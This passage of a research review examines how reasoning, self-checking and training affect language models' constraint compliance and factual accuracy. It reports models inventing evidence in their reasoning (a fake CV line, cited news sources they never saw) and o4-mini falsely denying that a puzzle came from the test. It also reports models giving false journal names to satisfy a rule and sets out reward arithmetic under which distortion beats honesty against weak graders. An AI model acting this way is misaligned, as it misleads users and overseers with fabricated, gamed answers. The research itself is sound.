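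Models complied less often when they had reasoned for longer. Harder problems also call for longer reasoning, so this alone doesn't show that longer reasoning lowers compliance. Fu and colleagues therefore made one small model reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. On the easiest set of problems, the share of constraints the model met fell steadily as they inserted "Wait" more times.

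They then trained the same model to solve problems under different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it met all the constraints on 80 of the 420 problems and scored 28.7% on a separate set of mathematics tests. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it met all the constraints on 60 problems and scored 39.8%. The fall in compliance is small, and chance may explain part of it, but it goes in the same direction as the other results.

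Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning restored some compliance. The share of problems on which Qwen3-32B met every constraint rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. This fits the idea that an instruction has less effect the further it is from the answer, though repeating it might help at any distance.

Adding constraints lowered accuracy in 21 of the 23 models, by anywhere from under a point to 23 points. This loss is different from distortion. A model that has to avoid commas may make more algebra mistakes, but a wrong answer doesn't help it avoid commas.

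Training can also reduce a model's compliance with constraints, separately from any effect of the reasoning it writes before answering. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. Its average on mathematics tests rose from 13.6% to 23.1%, while the share of problems on which it met every constraint fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one therefore mixes the effects of training with those of the written reasoning, so turning reasoning on and off within one model is more informative.

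### Large gains in newer models

In a newer test, reasoning improved results almost as much as it did on the journals-only rule. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives models programming problems with 12 style instructions, many of which conflict. For example, one might require indentation with tabs and another with two spaces. Each instruction has a priority, and the model must write working code that follows the highest-priority instruction in each conflict. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 15.5% of the problems with no reasoning and 60.9% at high reasoning effort.

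Two Claude models followed a different pattern, in which accuracy fell when reasoning went from off to low effort, then recovered at medium and high. With the reasoning mode off, they had used the visible answer to work through the conflicts before writing the code, but at low effort they stopped doing so. Turning off a reasoning mode therefore doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. Niimi's prompt forbade additional explanation, which would have kept models from reasoning in the visible answer and may have made the difference between settings larger than it would be in an ordinary chat.

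Longer reasoning did not always produce better results. Qwen3.5-397B, which typically wrote the longest reasoning on the coding problems (about 7,000 tokens), came ninth, while GPT-5.4, which wrote about 1,000, came first. The longer reasoning often checked every instruction several times without changing the answer. Long reasoning can also leave too few tokens for the answer. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when its token limit rose from 4,096 to 16,384.

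Strong reasoning models differ greatly in how well they follow instructions. IFBench, a test from the research institute Ai2, has 58 types of constraint, including one that forbids neighbouring words from starting with the same letter. Ai2 (2026) reported scores of 78.0% for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and between 54.3% and 58.6% for the leading Claude models, although Claude Opus 4.7 was close to GPT-5.5 in overall ability. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page is 83.3%, from Grok 4.3 at medium effort. A good score doesn't guarantee compliance on other tasks. Gemini 3 Flash broke the journals-only rule in 26% of its records even at its highest reasoning setting.

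### Constraints that resemble "journal articles only"

Under the journals-only rule, the model can make a yes-or-no decision about each paper before it writes the record, whereas it can break a ban on commas at any word. Among IFEval's constraints, a ban on certain words is perhaps the closest match to the journals-only rule, but thinking had no consistent effect on compliance with that ban. Models often need no help with such a ban. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, they avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time.

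The journals-only rule left far more room for improvement because the best-known papers on Niimi's topics appeared at conferences, so a model's first choices would usually break the rule. The coding test is similar, since a model that starts writing before working out the priorities will probably get one wrong. Comparable gains seem most likely when the obvious answers break the rule, the model can identify them as wrong, and it can produce others that qualify. A request for ten famous non-American films would meet all three conditions, but this is a prediction, since none of these studies tested such lists.

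Reasoning helps less with other constraints on facts. In Zhao and colleagues' study, models nearly always wrote an acceptable year, so reasoning could hardly have improved their compliance. KITAB's book-list task had the same structure as Niimi's, but when GPT-4 was told to list an author's books and then filter them, it gave only slightly fewer real books that failed the condition. GPT-4 is an older model and had to be prompted to reason, so a current model might do better. But filtering can't help much when a model can't recall a book's publication date or another book to replace it.

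The drop in journals-only violations also overstates the improvement in real compliance, because a conference paper can escape being counted as a violation if the model gives it a false journal name. A no-commas rule cannot be evaded this way, since any comma in the text breaks it whatever the model claims. In Niimi's experiment, false journal names could explain only a small part of the drop.

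## Why self-verification cannot supply missing facts

A model that reviews its draft could check whether each record obeys the journals-only rule and whether it is true. Checking truth is much harder in a closed-book setting, as the *Autoformer* record showed, because the draft contains no evidence of where a paper was published and the model can consult only the memory it used to write the draft.

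Consider again the draft that places *Autoformer* in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*. To judge whether it obeys the rule, the model needs to know what kind of venue that is. The name is in the draft, and the main journals and conferences in computer science appear so often in training data that a model will usually classify them correctly. (Some names mislead. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* is a journal, while *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* sounds like one but is the NeurIPS proceedings.)

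### What survives the two checks

If a self-check removes references that break the rule more reliably than it removes false ones, false references that obey the rule will make up a larger share of those that remain. This is an inference, because none of the studies here measured both rule-checking and fact-checking on the same list of references.

Suppose a model checks 100 candidate records against a rule that excludes conference papers: 60 true conference papers, 20 true journal articles and 20 false records that name journals. The rule check removes 54 of the conference papers. The model's fact check then keeps 98% of true records and 68% of false ones. Those two rates come from *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), in which Google's Gemma 3 27B judged its own answers to quiz questions. About 6 conference papers, 20 true journal articles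 and 14 false records remain. The share of false records has risen from 20% to about 35%, even though the checks removed some false records and added none.

If the model must still return a full list, it has to replace the entries it removed. The replacements come from the same memory, and because the famous conference papers are excluded, many will be papers the model recalls less well. Both the number and the share of false records can therefore rise.

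If this inference is right, violations should fall by more than false records do, as they did in both models Niimi tested. Most of the remaining errors should be ones the model can't detect from its draft alone, such as naming a real journal that didn't publish the paper. The bias should be weaker when the model knows the literature well, is allowed to return a shorter list, or can look records up. Reasoning should also improve real compliance less for a rule such as "papers with over 1,000 citations", because checking that rule takes the same kind of recall as checking the record.

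The inference doesn't predict one of Niimi's results, the large fall in ordinary errors, such as wrong years, when GPT-5.2 reasoned.

### More thinking on questions of fact

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested whether longer reasoning helps 14 models answer factual questions from memory. *Test-time scaling* means giving a trained model more computation while it answers, here by having it reason for longer. They used 800 short questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflect what people commonly want to know, and 824 from FRAMES. The FRAMES questions often combine several facts; one asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

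The researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because, with it, these models declined more than 80% of questions. Depending on the model, the researchers raised the effort setting or the token budget, or inserted "Wait" to prolong the reasoning, as Fu and colleagues did.

Longer reasoning did not reliably raise accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its number of correct answers barely changed. The clearest exceptions were Google's two Gemini 2.5 models, which gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA as their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. These models often ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning at the smallest budgets, and raising the budget to 2,048 tokens did not improve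 their SimpleQA scores further.

Wrong answers often became more common at higher reasoning effort. On SimpleQA, their share of all questions rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Zhao, Hooi and Ng found that, of the questions gpt-oss-20b got wrong at high effort but not at low effort, it had declined 95.0% at low effort and answered the other 5% correctly. The extra reasoning therefore produced new errors mostly by leading the model to answer questions it had previously declined, and rarely by overturning a right answer. Training models to reason can also make them less willing to decline, but this comparison was between two effort settings of the same trained model.

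Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B changed in the opposite direction: with longer reasoning, their wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points and more than 12 points, respectively. But on 93.1% of the questions that Grok-3 mini stopped getting wrong, it answered "I don't know" rather than correctly. For the Qwen model, the figure was 88.8%. Both models became more cautious without recalling much more. Niimi's prompt required ten complete records, so a more cautious model would have had little opportunity to withhold an answer.

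### Invented supporting evidence

The reasoning text from gpt-oss-20b shows how a model can convince itself of a wrong answer. The model was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence association. At low reasoning effort, it considered several years between 2009 and 2014 and declined to answer. At high effort, it settled on 2005, but the correct year was 1993. As support, it cited a line that might be on his CV, "Fellow of AAAI (2005)", and his name on a 2005 list on the association's website, though it had no access to either. It also invented the claim that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001, which would have ruled out the correct year.

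In a similar example, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to state the amount of a defendant's bond in a 2006 Florida case when it had a budget of 256 tokens. With 512 tokens, its reasoning summary cited CNN, *The New York Times* and summaries of court documents as all giving the figure as $2 million. The model had no search tool, and the bond was $3,000.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng describe this pattern as confirmation bias. As evidence, they report that on SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b first mentioned its eventual wrong answer 45.7% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. They call this "earlier", but the answer probably appeared later in tokens, because the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long. Most of that longer reasoning came after the model had named the answer, but the measurement can't show how much of it was a sincere check that failed and how much only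 built a case for the answer.

A model that checks the Autoformer record in this way could write that it remembers seeing the paper in the IEEE journal's table of contents. Its reasoning would look like verification but would contain no new evidence. Niimi didn't examine the models' reasoning, so we don't know whether this happened.

### An upper limit from information theory

Zhao, Hooi and Ng also prove a limit on what extra reasoning can do. Suppose a question *c* has *m* possible answers, each equally likely to be the correct one, *A*. Let *M* be the trained model, *T* everything it writes while working on the question, and *R* its final answer. The mutual information I(*A*; *M* | *c*) measures how much knowing the model's weights reduces uncertainty about *A*. It is zero if the training data never contained the fact or any clue to it.

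With no outside source, what the model writes depends only on the question, its weights, its earlier text and random sampling. The truth can influence the reasoning only through the weights, so the reasoning can't contain more information about *A* than the weights do. The final answer in turn depends only on the question, the reasoning and perhaps some further randomness, and so can't contain more information than the reasoning:

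I(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ I(*A*; *T* | *c*) ≤ I(*A*; *M* | *c*).

The next step turns information into a limit on accuracy. Before we see the model's answer, our uncertainty about *A* is log *m*. Suppose the model is wrong with probability *P*. After seeing its answer, we still need to know whether it is right, which is a yes-or-no matter and adds at most log 2 of uncertainty. If it is wrong, we also need to know which candidate is correct, which adds at most log *m* but arises only with probability *P*. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most log 2 + *P* log *m*. Subtracting this from log *m* gives the least information that the answer must contain, and that can't exceed I(*A*; *M* | *c*). Rearranging gives

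*P* ≥ 1 − (I(*A*; *M* | *c*) + log 2) / log *m*.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidate answers. If the weights contain no information about which is right, the model has a one-in-1,000 chance of answering correctly, however long it reasons. If they contain half the information needed to identify the answer, the model can be right at most about 60% of the time.

The formula counts "I don't know" as an error. To find the minimum share of false answers, we subtract the highest possible accuracy from the share of questions the model answers. With 1,000 candidates and no information, a model that answers every question gives false answers to at least 90% of them, while a model that answers half gives false answers to at least 40% of all questions. A rule that every field must contain a value pushes the answer rate towards 100%, and reasoning can't raise the limit on accuracy to compensate.

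The theorem treats answers to different questions as independent, so that knowing other facts doesn't help. This is nearly true of page numbers but not of journals, because a paper's topic and authors make some journals far more likely than others. Zhao, Hooi and Ng give a version for answers that aren't equally likely, and its limit is weaker when a good guess is often right. The theorem also assumes fixed weights and no search.

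The limit depends on what the weights contain, not on how easily the model can retrieve it. If a model has stored Autoformer's full publication record, the theorem doesn't rule out perfect accuracy on that record. The theorem also doesn't predict that longer reasoning will produce more false answers, since the increase in willingness to answer is an experimental finding.

A comparison with and without search fits this account. On 200 questions requiring hard-to-find information, GPT-5 mini with a search tool improved from 41.2% to 53.0% correct as it reasoned longer, and its wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

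### Reasoning as a way to retrieve stored facts

Some reasoning can still be much better than none. Zhao, Hooi and Ng compared six models' performance with thinking off (or set to minimal, for GPT-5) and with a modest amount of thinking. The table shows the results on SimpleQA. The remaining answers are abstentions.

| | Correct, no thinking | Correct, thinking | Wrong, no thinking | Wrong, thinking |
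|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 48.6% | 33.1% |

With thinking enabled, GPT-5 doubled its correct answers and gave fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had declined over 58% of the questions with thinking disabled, gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. The two Qwen models recalled no more than before but declined more often.

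This comparison is closer to Niimi's than the one between short and long reasoning, because Niimi ran GPT-5.2 with no reasoning and with a medium amount. It suggests that better recall could plausibly explain the fall in GPT-5.2's ordinary errors. The Gemini row also resembles Niimi's result for Gemini 3 Flash, whose average authenticity fell, although the models and tasks differ.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps with questions that need no logical steps. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. The repeated sentence contains no information about the question, so the benefit seems to come from the extra computation. When they varied the length, performance improved up to about 2,000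 tokens and then declined.

Related facts also help a model answer correctly. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but the right one after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length.

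The same process can spread errors. When every checkable fact in the reasoning was correct, 41.4% of final answers on SimpleQA Verified were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was false. Much of that gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts in the reasoning and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between different attempts at the same question. Keeping only reasoning whose stated facts were all correct would have raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, but the program that checked those facts had web search, and the model couldn't have made that selection from memory.

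Calderon, Yona and colleagues provide evidence that reasoning mostly retrieves facts instead of working them out. They counted a fact as stored if a model could reproduce it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. Among facts that models couldn't reliably recall without thinking, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored ones but at most about 20% of the others. They took the facts from Wikipedia articles, so the high storage rates they report for top models may not extend to the page numbers of research papers.

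Models may also be able to improve at recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't, by default, reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can improve this reasoning. The information limit allows this improvement because the training helps a model use what it has stored.

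### Revising test questions under explicit rules

Niimi's models had to find and fix their own mistakes without help. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, made the task easier by telling models which of their answers had failed. They asked eight models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. A valid new item had to be clear and fairly simple, have a tempting wrong answer and a single correct one, and not copy an existing item from the test.

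In each of 64 sessions, a model wrote four items, and three language models judged them. For each failed item, the model explained what had gone wrong, wrote advice to itself, and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 0.230 to 0.441.

Much of that rise could come from having a second try. Items that passed the first time kept their pass, so the score could not fall. If every retry had the same 23% chance of success as a first attempt, the final rate would be about 0.41. The actual rate implies that about 27% of retries succeeded. A retry without advice did about as well as two of the three kinds of self-written advice, though having the model explain its mistake did somewhat better.

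When a revision failed, it had the same kind of fault as before in 85.4% of cases. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce 74.7%, since a few kinds of fault accounted for most failures. The excess over chance is real, but it is only about 11 points.

Models marketed for their reasoning did not improve more than the others. The paper reports average gains of 0.036 for the reasoning models and 0.111 for the rest. These averages don't match its own pass rates for each model, which give a gain of about 0.22 for both groups.

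One case closely resembles distortion. OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known puzzle about lily pads covering a lake and wrote in its reasoning that the puzzle was not part of the test, although it is one of the standard items. On its second attempt, it gave the same justification and submitted the same puzzle. Its reasoning addressed the rule against copying, but with a false claim about where the puzzle came from. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the test's original items when asked, so this may have been a failure to retrieve a known fact.

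The experiment is better evidence about repair than about detection, because the judges found the faults. The judges also agreed only moderately with human reviewers. Writing puzzles differs from recalling references, so the results don't show how often a model would keep a false journal name after being told it was wrong.

### Self-checks that reduce errors

Some self-checks make factual answers more accurate. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 quiz questions from memory, judged each answer, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the improvement. Reviewing its finished answer must have let the model use information it hadn't used the first time.

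A model can learn something from consulting its own memory twice. A person may fail to recall a name but recognise it on hearing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a similar difference in language models, which learn to verify a fact before they can produce it. But the models could also accept outdated answers as true, and more reasoning effort did not appear to close the gap between verifying and producing.

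Checking its own answers reduced Gemma's errors by only about 15%. The model endorsed 68% of its wrong answers, and when it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time. It was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than at rejecting its own. The test used quiz questions, and Gemma could already answer three-quarters of them. Self-checking would probably work less well for the issue number of a little-known article.

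Self-checks work best when the evidence is in the text the model is given. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) reports higher scores when models reviewed their answers, especially on questions that combine several statements. It attributes much of the gain to fixing inconsistencies between those statements, which a model can do using the question and its draft. It also suggests that the review may help the model recall stored knowledge.

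A model's check of its own answers can fail even when evidence is available. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six fairly small open models on questions about medical images. When checking their own work, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers. Each model was also more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, even after the researchers adjusted for its general tendency to accept answers.

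Hiding a model's draft from it, so that it can't simply agree with itself, often fails to remove the error. When Jin and colleagues had models solve the same problems again without seeing their earlier answers, the models repeated the original error, or gave one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found a small benefit from a related method, in which models answered separate questions about a solution without seeing it. Six of eight models corrected themselves more successfully with this method.

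Jin and colleagues turned each disagreement into a specific question about the image and used the observation to settle it. This reduced false acceptances by 14.6% compared with the best method that hid the draft. The image supplied evidence that could contradict the answer, but a model checking Autoformer's venue from memory has no such evidence.

Other self-checks reduce errors mainly by withholding answers. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models to answer a question, test that answer with a related question, answer the original again, and decline if the two answers disagreed. In Gemma 3 12B, one version of the training cut wrong answers on TriviaQA from 23.1% to 7.2%, while correct answers fell from 76.8% to 70.9%. Correct answers fell in all eight models. These results don't show whether the models had better answers in memory, because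 the training taught them only to keep an answer or decline.

Voting among repeated answers worked in much the same way. Zhao, Hooi and Ng had five models answer each question 15 times and took the most common response. The rate of wrong answers fell for all five, mostly because "I don't know" replaced them.

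## How training discourages models from admitting a task cannot be done

A model that can recall only three journal articles on a topic could list them and stop. Whether it does depends partly on how it was trained. After *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text, developers refine its behaviour in *post-training*. They often use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. If admitting failure never scores well, reinforcement learning does not encourage it.

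### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who guess in exams because a blank earns nothing. Some facts, such as birthdays and probably the issue numbers of journal articles, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on errors about such facts for a freshly pretrained model whose probabilities match real frequencies. Its error rate should be at least close to the share of those facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

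A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but models often don't, even when the prompt invites it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under that rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

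Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly, and a guess at any of the other 40 has a 10% chance of being right. One model declines to answer those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and ranks higher, with a score of about 64, even though about 36 of its answers are false.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine, IFEval, gives a zero both to a model that explains why it can't meet a constraint and to a model that ignores the constraint.

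Kalai and colleagues propose taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the instructions state openly. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering beats declining only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points when t is 0.9. With a 3-point penalty, the guessing model in the example above would score about −44, and the cautious one would still score 60.

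Kalai and colleagues' argument is about incentives, and they didn't train models to test it. Developers also don't have to use a benchmark's scoring rule as the reward in training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to *reward models*, which developers train to score a language model's answers. If a reward model scores long, confident answers above accurate ones, reinforcement learning will push the language model towards detailed fabrications.

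### When a false record pays

Similar arithmetic applies to output constraints. The rewards below are an illustration, not a description of any laboratory's actual reward.

Suppose an answer that appears to meet the constraint earns 1 point, while an honest admission or a constraint violation earns 0. A grader catches a false answer with probability q, and the model then loses k points. A distorted record earns on average

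(1 − q) − qk = 1 − q(1 + k).

Distortion therefore pays better than honesty when q is below 1/(1 + k).

If the penalty k is 3, the threshold is 25%. A grader that mostly checks that each field contains the right kind of entry might catch only 5% of distorted records, so a distorted record would earn 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 points on average, nearly as much as a true one. If the grader looked up every record in a bibliographic database and caught 60% of the distorted ones, a distorted record would earn an average of 0.40 − 1.80 = −1.40 points. The model would then do better to admit that it had no suitable article, or to cite the conference paper correctly.

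This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues, except that the model only needs a good chance that the grader will accept its answer, rather than confidence that the answer is true. The two conditions are nearly the same when the grader has an answer key, but they differ when it can check only the form of a record. A model could then earn a reward for placing *Autoformer* in an IEEE journal even if nothing in its memory supported that venue.

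Heavier penalties don't help much when detection is poor. If the grader catches only 5% of distortions, the penalty has to exceed 19 points before distortion scores worse on average than an honest admission. Training could also reward admissions. If an admission scored half a point, distortion with a 3-point penalty would score better on average only when the grader caught fewer than 12.5% of distortions, instead of 25%. But the model might then also decline requests that it could have met.

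The illustration treats the model as if it calculated its expected reward, but it doesn't need to, because training strengthens whatever responses earn points. If a model never produced a distorted record during training, training would have no such response to strengthen.

### Mathematics training that removed refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested what happens when training never rewards a model for admitting it cannot answer. They trained four open models, with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but every problem had an answer, so this reply always earned 0.

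After this training, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The models' average refusal rates were already low before training, between 0% and about 20%.

To make more unanswerable problems, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini delete or alter information in solvable ones. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and then erases one of them. The problem gives the average of the remaining numbers and asks which one was erased. With the words "starting with 1" deleted, many answers are possible. A model given the standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers, did the algebra correctly, and answered 37. It supplied a detail that let it produce the required answer, like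 a model that gives a conference paper a journal name.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced 10% of the problems with altered ones, for which the model earned the point only by refusing. The table shows results after standard training and after training with the altered problems.

| | Refusals: unanswerable word problems | Refusals: unanswerable factual questions | Refusals: altered competition problems | Correct: solvable competition problems (AMC 2023) |
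|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models refused far more often than before any of this training. The smallest barely changed on the mathematics questions, though its average refusal rate reached about 90% when altered problems made up 30% of the training set. The accuracy losses in the last column are among the largest in the study, but that test has only 40 questions. On the four other sets of solvable problems, accuracy changed by 5 points or less. Larger shares of altered problems reduced accuracy more. When they made up 50% of the training set, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

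The new training still didn't penalise wrong answers. A model that guessed wrongly at a solvable problem got 0, the same as if it had declined. A model therefore maximises its reward by refusing only when the problem is more likely to be unanswerable than its answer is to be right. That should teach it to recognise impossible requests, but not to admit that it can't recall something that exists. For the journals-only prompt, this training might help if no tenth famous article exists, and help less if one exists but the model can't recall it.

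The factual results don't establish that training on mathematical problems had a broader effect. The factual questions were ones that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues had no matching set of answerable factual questions, so the models may also have started refusing questions they could have answered. In a hand-checked sample, about 13% of o3-mini's alterations to the mathematical problems had failed to produce a valid unanswerable problem, so the training may sometimes have rewarded refusals of solvable ones.

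### Reasoning models on a wider range of questions

Shi and colleagues trained the models themselves, so they could measure each one before and after training. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 existing models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with false premises, unknown answers or missing details. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A good response would point out that the weight is missing or ask for it. A language model classified each response as abstaining or not, and was correct on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

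Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek's R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. They also abstained less often in mathematics and science, although s1.1 was more accurate than Qwen on answerable questions in those subjects. The models expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning text than in their final answers, so some of the doubt did not reach the user.

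The study also examined Tülu 3, a family of open models whose makers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Training on example answers, and then on people's preferences between answers, improved abstention for most kinds of question, but not for those with missing context. The next stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, reduced abstention. This stage is the closest in the study to rewarding a model for meeting an output constraint, but it mixed the two kinds of task, so we can't tell which caused the drop.

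Model size had almost no effect on abstention, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. A system prompt (standing instructions that a developer gives a model) describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models, without causing many needless abstentions. Prompting can therefore reduce the learned reluctance to decline, at least for questions like these. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their abstention rates are weak evidence about current commercial models.

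### A reward for stopping early

A more recent study, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap in small open models. It compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if it was. The reasoning models did worse at abstaining than at answering. The ordinary models showed the opposite pattern, driven by four of the six families.

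The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than people did. In a separate experiment, 83 participants recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The comparison is loose, because the participants had seen examples of both kinds and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models wrote free-form answers.

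The reasoning models usually noticed the gap early. They needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, and then they kept going. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore designed a reward that penalises reasoning past that point:

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − s)/n.

Here a is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and s is the position of the first sentence that mentions the missing information. Suppose a model first mentions the missing information in its fifth sentence. If it stops after the sixth and abstains, it earns about 0.92. If it continues to the twentieth, it earns 0.63 for abstaining or 0.13 for guessing.

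A model could also raise its reward by delaying its first mention of the gap, but the trained models didn't do this. Instead, their reasoning on unanswerable questions shortened from 1,261 tokens to 591. The results section reports that abstention improved by 17.5 points on average, although the abstract gives 14.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points.

Two simpler rewards also improved abstention. One scored only whether the answer or abstention was correct, and it lowered accuracy by 2 points. The other added a flat penalty for length and lowered accuracy by 9 points. Under the reward for correctness alone, the models still wrote 1,170 tokens on unanswerable questions, so abstention can improve without much shorter reasoning. All three rewards gave credit for correct abstention and were used with a training set in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. These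 shared features probably explain most of the improvement in abstention, while the reward for stopping early mainly made the reasoning more efficient.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained only four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They drew the training and test questions from the same two benchmarks, although no question appeared in both sets. The improvement might be smaller on larger models or on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

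### Missing tools and missing files

A model may also be unable to do a task because it lacks a tool. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools, such as one that looks up a restaurant's address, and then withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judged whether each response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one. The requests in the no-tools test named the tool to use, so an honest model couldn't comply. In that respect they resemble an output constraint that no truthful answer can meet.

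Yin and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool-use tasks, using the same data and reward. One acted directly, and the other had to write out its reasoning before acting.

| | No tools: hallucinated | Irrelevant tool: hallucinated | Score on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then act | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

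They conclude that the increase in hallucination is more closely linked to the reasoning step than to reinforcement learning in general. The two kinds of training did have very different effects, but the version that reasoned also learned the tool-use tasks much better, so it may simply have learned a stronger habit of calling tools. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on primary-school mathematics, with no tools involved, also raised hallucination on both tests.

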